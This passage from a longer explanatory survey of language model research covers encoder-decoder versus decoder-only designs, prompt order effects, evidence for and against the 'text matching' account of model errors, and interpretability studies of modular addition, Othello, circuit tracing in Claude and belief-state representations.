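| After tuning, with examples | 61.32 | 59.02 | 62.54 |

The large difference before tuning may come more from the training task than from the design. The encoder-decoder took the first half of each training passage as input and learned to predict only the second half, so it had half as many predictions to learn from as the decoder-only model. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the benchmarks resemble the decoder-only model's training task more than the encoder-decoder's.

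Tuning brought the two designs' scores close together, and which design was ahead varied with size. At 2 billion weights, the decoder-only model scored 53.84 without examples and the encoder-decoder scored 50.19. Changing the mask often made more difference than changing the design. The last column shows a model that trained with an ordinary causal mask and switched to a prefix mask only for tuning. At 8 billion weights, the switch raised the score without examples by almost 5 points, but at 4 billion, it lowered the score with examples from 57.22 to 55.95.

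*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025), a second Google project with the same lead author, converted trained decoder-only models into encoder-decoders. The team copied the weights of Google's Gemma 2 into both an encoder and a decoder, removed the encoder's causal mask, and continued training on up to 2 trillion tokens. Before instruction tuning, the smaller converted model, with 2 billion weights in each stack, averaged 49.7, compared with 47.9 for the original. After instruction tuning and training on human feedback, the converted model scored 46.1 and the original 39.0 on a different set of tests. The converted model has twice as many weights, but each token passes through only one of the stacks, so answering takes about as much compute as before.

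Longer training alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since the original Gemma 2 scored only 48.57 before instruction tuning even after training on another 6 trillion tokens. The encoder's mask mattered more. When the researchers kept it causal, the converted model lost 4.1 points before tuning and 4.7 after. That put it below the original Gemma 2 before tuning but still 2.7 points above it afterwards, so the second stack also helps.

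The successor also offers a test of the attention degeneration argument. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) converted Gemma 3 models into encoder-decoders that can also process images. Partly inspired by Fu and colleagues, they merged self-attention and cross-attention into one joint step, the feature that Fu and colleagues had blamed for attention degeneration. In a trial on an earlier model, the joint step lowered the average score only from 47.8 to 47.5 and reduced the number of weights by 6.5%.

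The largest T5Gemma 2 model, with 4 billion weights in each stack, also did better than its Gemma 3 counterpart on most tests with long inputs. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text, it scored 83.1 against Gemma 3's 61.3 at 32,000 tokens after post-training. At 128,000 tokens it did worse, scoring 39.5 against 46.9. These tests mainly vary the length of the input, so joint attention could still cause trouble in very long outputs.

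Almost all current large language models are decoder-only, but that may not be the best design for every training task. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens in a block of text instead of predicting only the next token. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that these models consistently do better with an encoder-decoder design than with a decoder-only one, given the same compute.

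### Processing the prompt before the question

If a document comes before a question, a decoder-only model computes the same hidden states for the document, and therefore the same keys and values, whatever the question is. The model can compare the document with the question only at the question's positions or later. Attention can still find the relevant passage, because the queries at those positions can depend on the question.

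This may be why the models that Geva and colleagues studied first retrieved many irrelevant attributes of a subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", the position of "Beats Music" can't contain information about which attribute is needed, because "is owned by" comes later. An encoder could in principle select the owner straight away, but Geva and colleagues tested only decoder-only models.

Training could still teach early positions to prepare information for what is likely to come later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from a simpler possibility, that information used to predict the next token also happens to be useful later. The researchers trained models with a procedure that never adjusts the computation at one position to improve predictions at later ones. The results suggest that models the size of GPT-2 prepare little information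 specifically for later positions, and that such preparation matters more in larger models. In Gemma 2, however, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that features prepared for later positions contributed less to predicting upcoming tokens than features that serve the next token.

Hidden states that don't depend on the question can be useful for answering it. In *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3, which represents an image with 256 tokens. The hidden states of these tokens can depend on the other image tokens but not on a question that follows the image. The researchers trained a small component to delete 80% of the image tokens after the fifth layer, using only the tokens' hidden states. The model then scored 68.8 on questions about charts, compared with 62.2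 when a fixed rule chose which tokens to delete based on how much attention they received from the whole prompt. Because the researchers tuned the model separately for each kind of task, the component could learn what chart questions usually require without access to the particular question.

### Reordering and repeating the prompt

Moving text within the prompt can change a decoder-only model's answer. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoder-only models, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights, multiple-choice questions about short passages. Accuracy averaged 69.26% when the passage came first and 54.54% when it came after the question and options. The difference was only 2.30 percentage points for Flan-T5, a family of encoder-decoder models, and 0.02 points for encoder-only models such as BERT.

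Putting the passage last gave about the same accuracy as leaving it out. The models could repeat the options at least as accurately as in the other order, so they still had access to them. Unfamiliarity with the format didn't seem to be the main problem either, since the accuracy gap between the two orders was about the same with and without instruction tuning, and five worked examples in the passage-last order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

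Ok and Lee attribute the gap between the two orders to the causal mask. When the options come before the passage, the options' hidden states can't reflect anything in it. A small gap in older models could also mean that they answered poorly in both orders, so the strongest evidence comes from interventions in the decoder-only models.

| Order and intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.26% |
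| Same order, with attention from the options to the passage blocked | 42.46% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.54% |
| Same order, with the options' hidden states copied from the passage-first run | 60.49% |
| Same order, with the options repeated at the end | 62.76% |

Copying in hidden states that reflect the passage recovers some of the lost accuracy, as we would expect if the explanation is right. Blocking attention to the passage has a larger effect than it would if it only recreated the other order, so it probably also disrupts the model in other ways.

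The mask alone doesn't prevent a model from answering correctly when the passage comes last. The positions in the passage can draw on the question and options before them, so a model could compare the options with the passage while processing it. The final position can draw on everything. These models evidently didn't learn to do this well, so the result depends on training as well as on the mask. Asking the models to write out their reasoning roughly halved the gap, to 7.47 points.

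Repeating the whole prompt lets every token in the second copy draw on the complete first copy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models answered without written reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. One task was to find the 25th name in a list of 50, with the question placed after the list. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.33% to 97.33%, presumably because the second copy of the list came after the question. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help.

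Repetition helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question, which also fits the explanation based on the mask. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway.

In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the input raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on seven tests from 66.9 to 68.5 but lowered its MMLU score from 62.5 to 60.3. Repetition also doubles the number of keys and values the model must store. The researchers then trained a small component to select the 15% of tokens hardest to predict from the text before them. Repeating only those tokens gave an average of 68.3 and an MMLU score of 63.2, both higher than without repetition.

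## Which errors should appear if models work by matching text?

The best-known version of the matching account comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training text, based on how likely they are to go together and without reference to what they mean. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls the models "n-gram models on steroids" and compares them to giant memories that don't reliably return what went into them. The abstract of a related talk, *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?*, uses the term "approximate retrieval" and warns against mistaking this for reasoning or planning.

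Approximate retrieval is the idea that training compresses an impossibly large table of n-gram counts into a much smaller function, which also covers text that nobody has written. The term doesn't refer to looking up documents.

Correct answers are weak evidence for or against such a flexible claim. GPT-4 solved 30% of problems in Blocks World, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, which was more than earlier models solved. In an article for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati asked whether this improvement came from actual planning or from better approximate retrieval. Errors are more informative, because a system that relies on similar text should fail where similar text is missing or misleading.

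If models work by matching text, they should make three kinds of error. A model that learns a fact from sentences in one order should have trouble recalling it in the reverse order. It should do better on common tasks and likely answers than on rare ones, even where frequency shouldn't matter. Given an altered version of a familiar problem, it should tend to answer the original. Researchers have tested for all three, but most of the best-known scores come from models released in 2023 and 2024 and are out of date.

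### Facts in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people. For some facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". There were 30 facts of each kind, and the model saw each in 30 wordings. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model then answered correctly.

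| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly.)

When the training statements always put a person's name before their description, models prompted with the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Changing the model size, adding more training statements, and including other facts in both orders did not help.

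Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers suspect that the training text rarely mentions the parent first, but they could not check this.

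We would expect these failures from a system that learns how text continues, but not from one that retrieves passages. A keyword search for "A Journey Through Time" would find the sentence about Barrington even though her name comes first. GPT-4 could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training puts facts into the weights. The dual form suggests one explanation. A training step mainly changes the output for inputs similar to the one it used, and the input that preceded the description contained the name. *DiffER* (2026) likewise describes the feed-forward layers as one-way memories, in which a key gives access to a value but not the reverse.

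How a model is trained strongly affects how well it handles reversed facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed facts. They explain that more ordinary text doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare, so even trillions of tokens may not contain them in both orders.

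*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change to the fine-tuning data raised a one-billion-weight model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. It also proves that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the reversal curse when trained on such data, so the decoder-only design does not make the curse unavoidable. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models recall a fact in reverse only if training makes them predict the item that originally came first. Even then, the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries, so they can learn to answer questions in both directions without learning that both express the same fact.

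A fair test must also use facts that can be reversed. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". A model that learns that dogs are animals, for instance, should not conclude that animals are dogs. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using descriptions that were each meant to fit only one person.

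The near-zero starting point in the experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that ordinary fine-tuning still produced the reversal curse in a small model in 2026. It doesn't show how often the largest current models fail this way on facts from their main training. Asking a new chatbot about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son wouldn't answer that question, because discussions of that example have since put the fact online in both directions.

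### Common tasks and likely answers

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding a shift of 13 is no harder in principle than decoding a shift of 2. People often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers online, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much better at decoding rot-13 than a shift of 2.

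They also predicted that models would do better when the decoded message was likely as English text. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

Although only one answer fits a coded message, P(answer) still matters if the model is not completely sure how the cipher works. Suppose, with invented numbers, the model estimates that the correct answer fits the message 20 times as well as a near miss. If the two are equally likely as English, the model favors the correct answer by 20 to 1. If the near miss is 100 times as likely as English, the model favors the near miss by 5 to 1.

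To test this, McCoy and colleagues took sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words to get less likely sentences, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled those words to get very unlikely ones. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the very unlikely ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. Its mistakes could be fluent, as when it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

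These results show that the statistics of ordinary text influence a task where they should be irrelevant. But GPT-4 still got 13% of the very unlikely sentences right, and it could hardly have found those answers in a stored passage, because the researchers had shuffled the sentences themselves. McCoy and colleagues claim only that such cases are harder for language models, not impossible.

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, but the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, its accuracy was 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the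 second letters. However, it used far more tokens to reason about the second letters, and the accuracy gap returned on harder tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

Results from 2025 similarly show that models do better when the correct answer is likely text. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model without o1's reasoning training, on a cipher with a shift of 12. In its best setting, the model got 36% of natural text and 20% of random text exactly right. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it tested often made mistakes with names, which are hard to guess from the rest of a message. These percentages are out of date because much stronger models have since appeared, though unlikely answers may still be relatively harder.

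### Familiar tasks with different rules

27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, where 7 + 5 makes one nine and three ones. The method of adding and carrying is the same, but most of the sums in a model's training text are in base 10. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used this task and ten others to test whether models could apply familiar methods under unfamiliar rules.

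When asked to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It did better than that in two bases common in computing, scoring 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16. In chess, it judged whether four-move openings were legal with 87.8% accuracy. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, barely better than guessing.

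The models could have failed because they misinterpreted the new rules, so Wu and colleagues included an easier question about each rule. GPT-4 gave the right next number in 90% of the base 9 questions and the right starting positions for the swapped chess pieces every time. An early version of Claude got 47.5% on the base 9 questions. Without written steps, it scored 99.8% on sums in base 10 and 0.2% on sums in base 9, much as if it had added in base 10 both times.

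GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Its weights had not changed, which means that much of the original gap came from not reliably applying a method the model could already use. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

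The comparison may also be unfair in places, because sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and finding a note of a melody in an unfamiliar key may take an extra step. People would probably also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could overcome the difficulty with enough time, but they did not test anyone.

Small models still had this problem in 2025, even after reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave models questions with rules that contradicted real-world facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. In their written reasoning, the models fell back on what they had memorized. Models this small are a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

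### Altered school problems

Developers have long tested models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, so some of its questions may have ended up in training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions by adding relevant clauses, such as a discount on a phone bill, and other versions by adding a clause that should not change the answer. The table shows five of the 25 models they tested.

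| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models compare each question with similar ones from training and try to reproduce the steps of their solutions. The results for new names and numbers are weak evidence for this, because GPT-4o's score hardly changed and o1-mini's rose slightly. The original score is also based on only 100 questions, so three more or fewer correct answers would change it by 3 percentage points.

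Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models using a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and when the analysis accounted for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

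The remaining differences had more than one cause. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities before solving the problem. There were only two models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under a test proposed by critics, but don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument.

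Small models still do worse on the new versions. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) found this for three models with 4 billion to 8 billion weights, although training focused on the logical relations in a problem raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 52.9% to 79.6%. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports a drop for every model it tested. The larger numbers could also explain part of these drops.

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In most school problems every number matters, so a model that had learned to use them all would make this mistake. With eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, some models scored about the same,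 while others improved considerably.

The expected answers to some of these questions are debatable, however. One question is how much more 10 loaves at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60, the difference in what we paid. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. This is a mistake if the donation is irrelevant, but the word "if" suggests that it matters. Part of the drop may therefore come from ambiguous wording.

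*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) found different results with the same 100 problems. It altered them in seven ways and gradually increased the size of the changes. Adding irrelevant material made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording.

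### Other causes of the same errors

People make some of these mistakes too. They recognize common words faster than rare ones, and they are more likely to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion. In a French experiment from around 1980, schoolchildren were told how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked the captain's age. Many used those numbers to calculate an answer. This doesn't show that the children could only repeat text. They had probably learned that school problems contain the numbers needed to solve them.

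Bayes' rule also predicts the effect of likely answers without assuming that the model has stored any passages. A system that had learned a fully general but slightly unreliable way to decode ciphers would still do best by favoring answers that make sense, as a person does when reading bad handwriting. The effect shows that the model uses what it learned about ordinary text, which is true under every account of how it works.

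Irrelevant material and rare tasks cause considerably fewer errors in stronger models, which counts against the idea that next-token prediction makes such errors unavoidable. Someone who favors approximate retrieval could reply that newer models have seen more variations, including the published tests. Without access to the training text, we can't rule this out for any particular test. But the more new versions of a problem a model can handle, the less its procedure resembles retrieval, and a procedure that works for any names and numbers resembles it very little.

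The remaining problem with reversed facts supports the narrower claim that a model can learn a statement without learning everything that follows from it. None of these tests directly addresses the claim by Bender and colleagues that language models have no access to meaning, because understanding a cipher's message is neither necessary nor sufficient for decoding it correctly.

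## What do models compute that text matching does not describe?

Researchers can learn little from a model's errors about how it gets an answer right. To study that, they look inside the network for an intermediate result, such as the position of a piece on a board. They then change that result and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. The clearest cases come from small networks trained on a single task, because the researchers know exactly what a correct computation must produce.

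### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems.

The network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding matrix supplies its sine and cosine. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the values for the two numbers:

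cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output matrices then give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113.

On an ordinary clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but 1 and 3 score 0.87. With 113 hours, the neighbors' scores would be even closer to 1, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores −1.97.

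Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the computation. When they kept only the five frequencies in the final scores, the loss fell by 70%, so everything else in the scores was slightly harmful. When they removed the ten directions in the feed-forward layer's output that carry the sines and cosines at these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

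The network learned this method gradually. It soon got every training problem right but failed on new ones, and its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training problems. This delayed jump is called grokking. To find out what happened in between, the researchers measured the loss on the training problems with the five frequencies removed. This loss fell for the first 1,400 passes, so the network was learning the answers without those frequencies. The loss then rose until about pass 9,400, while the ordinary training loss stayed flat, so the network was gradually switching from memorized answers to trigonometry on problems it already got right.

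Accuracy on new problems jumped only after that, while weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, removed what remained of the memorized solution. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalized. With enough training problems, they generalized without delay. So "it retrieves memorized answers" was a fair description of this network only early in training.

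Later work found the same method in networks that multiply modulo a prime, a task that seemed to need a different one. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 is 3⁷, which equals 3. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that, in terms of exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies and adds on a circle. Its algorithm had looked much more complicated because researchers had analyzed it in terms of the numbers themselves, where it appeared to use every frequency at once.

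### A board reconstructed from moves

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times, but the game record lists only the squares where players placed discs.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT on 20 million such records of random legal games, without giving it the rules or a board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. They also trained a model on data that left out every game starting with one particular opening move of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been recalling whole sequences of moves.

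To look for a representation of the board inside the model, researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the content of each square from the model's hidden states. The probe's error rate was as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a model with random weights. However, the probe had its own layer of neurons, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it might have been computing the board instead of finding it in the hidden states.

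The stronger evidence comes from changing the hidden states. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe's output changed to a different color for one disc, then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 without the adjustment to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so no training game could have contained a continuation from it. The average in those cases fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

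*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then found a simpler way to read the board. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, gets up to 99.6% of the squares right when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Adding a single vector to the hidden state in each layer was enough to flip a disc, and lowered the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

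A high probe score can mislead if most of the answer is easy to predict from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how well one can predict the board from who placed each disc, ignoring flips. This method gets about 81% of the squares right for "mine" and "yours", well below the linear probe's 99%. For black and white, it gets 80% right while a linear probe gets only 74%, so that probe score would be no evidence that the model keeps track of flips.

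*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the interventions show that the model learned a representation of the board that plays a role in its predictions, but not that it can discover new rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) has since applied the same kind of intervention to models trained on more than one set of rules.

### Intermediate steps in a commercial model

A general language model is harder to study, because nobody knows in advance which intermediate results to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Using the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers label each feature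 by looking at texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph of how features raise or lower the activity of other features and the scores of possible outputs.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened or suppressed features in Claude itself. They finalized the labels and groupings before measuring the effects.

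One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To complete it, the model has to identify the state and then recall its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that did not pass through Texas, so the model was using two-step recall and a direct association at once.

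Claude used two paths to add 36 and 59. One used the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95. The last-digit features amount to a memorized table of one-digit sums, so this part is a kind of lookup, but the table works for any numbers that end in those digits. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one.

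The model also used the same addition table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 plus 9 helped produce the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the year to 1998. An exact match with a stored citation could also have supplied 1995, but it would not explain the three-year shift.

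Claude also selected some rhymes in advance. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words before the rhyme changed to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. They found features for upcoming rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied. Either Claude doesn't always choose its rhyme in advance, or the replacement model lacks some of the features.

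In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labeled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. Similarity between the words of the prompts can't explain this, because the key words share no tokens.

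These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The replacement model takes its attention patterns from Claude without explaining them, and it needs an uninterpretable correction wherever its features don't fully reproduce Claude's computation. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally strong, such as the change from opposites to synonyms, which took six times the normal activation. Some effects of one feature on another follow automatically from how the researchers apply a change, so outputs such as "Sacramento" and "1998" are better evidence than the graphs.

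### Beliefs about a hidden process

Sometimes a good prediction depends on something that never appears in the text. Suppose a process writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and keeps repeating this. A reader who starts at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is. The reader's belief state is the probability of each possible position. After each token x, Bayes' rule updates it:

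η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is a row of probabilities, T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of writing x while moving from one position to another, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries.

| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
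| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

After either "1, 0" or "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the belief states and the predictions for the token after that are different. A program that only had to predict the next token at this point could treat the two contexts as the same.

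In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on processes of this type, then used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the transformers' hidden states. For one process, which has three hidden states of its own, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal from the transformer's hidden states, which have 64 entries each. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the fractal disappeared.

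In another process, every third digit was the XOR of the two random digits before it. This process has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the model kept distinctions that don't affect the next-token prediction, though the researchers had to combine hidden states from all the layers to see them.

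The regression shows that the hidden states contain this information, but Shai and colleagues did not alter the belief states to see whether the predictions changed. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a stricter test. A proposed set of internal states must also predict the transitions in new data and affect the output in specific ways when researchers intervene. The test includes a comparison with an untrained transformer.

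The evidence is weaker for natural language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden variable with eight states steered a teacher model's writing, and a student model trained on the resulting text. Regression could recover the belief states from the student. But a comparison model trained with the same state frequencies, but without the rule linking each state to the next, came within about 0.08 of the student's R². So most of the fit came from recognizing the current state, and only a little from learning how the states follow one another. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which searches for such structures in large pretrained models, warns that a group of features can produce a similar shape just by dividing up one property of the context. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that the representations are often curved, so a linear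 probe may describe them poorly.

### Facts scattered across training documents

Models can also combine evidence from separate training documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with made-up names, such as the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no statement identified it. Each of the five places had 5,045 statements, the distances contained some random error, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from the place it was paired with.

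The researchers then asked which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. GPT-3.5 gave the right answers more often than it gave those same answers to questions about the other places, which served as the baseline. After training on individual coin flips, models could report whether a coin was biased. After training on single inputs and outputs of a function, such as dividing by 3 and rounding down, they could often write its definition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both attempted, but the results were unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some functions.

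The training statement most similar to a question about City 50337 contains a distance, so copying its continuation would give a number of kilometers. A model could in principle recall many such statements and compare them when it receives the question. But GPT-3.5 did much worse with up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning, so the researchers think the model combined the evidence during training. This comparison isn't quite fair, because fine-tuning used thousands of documents for each place. However, increasing the number of documents in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference.

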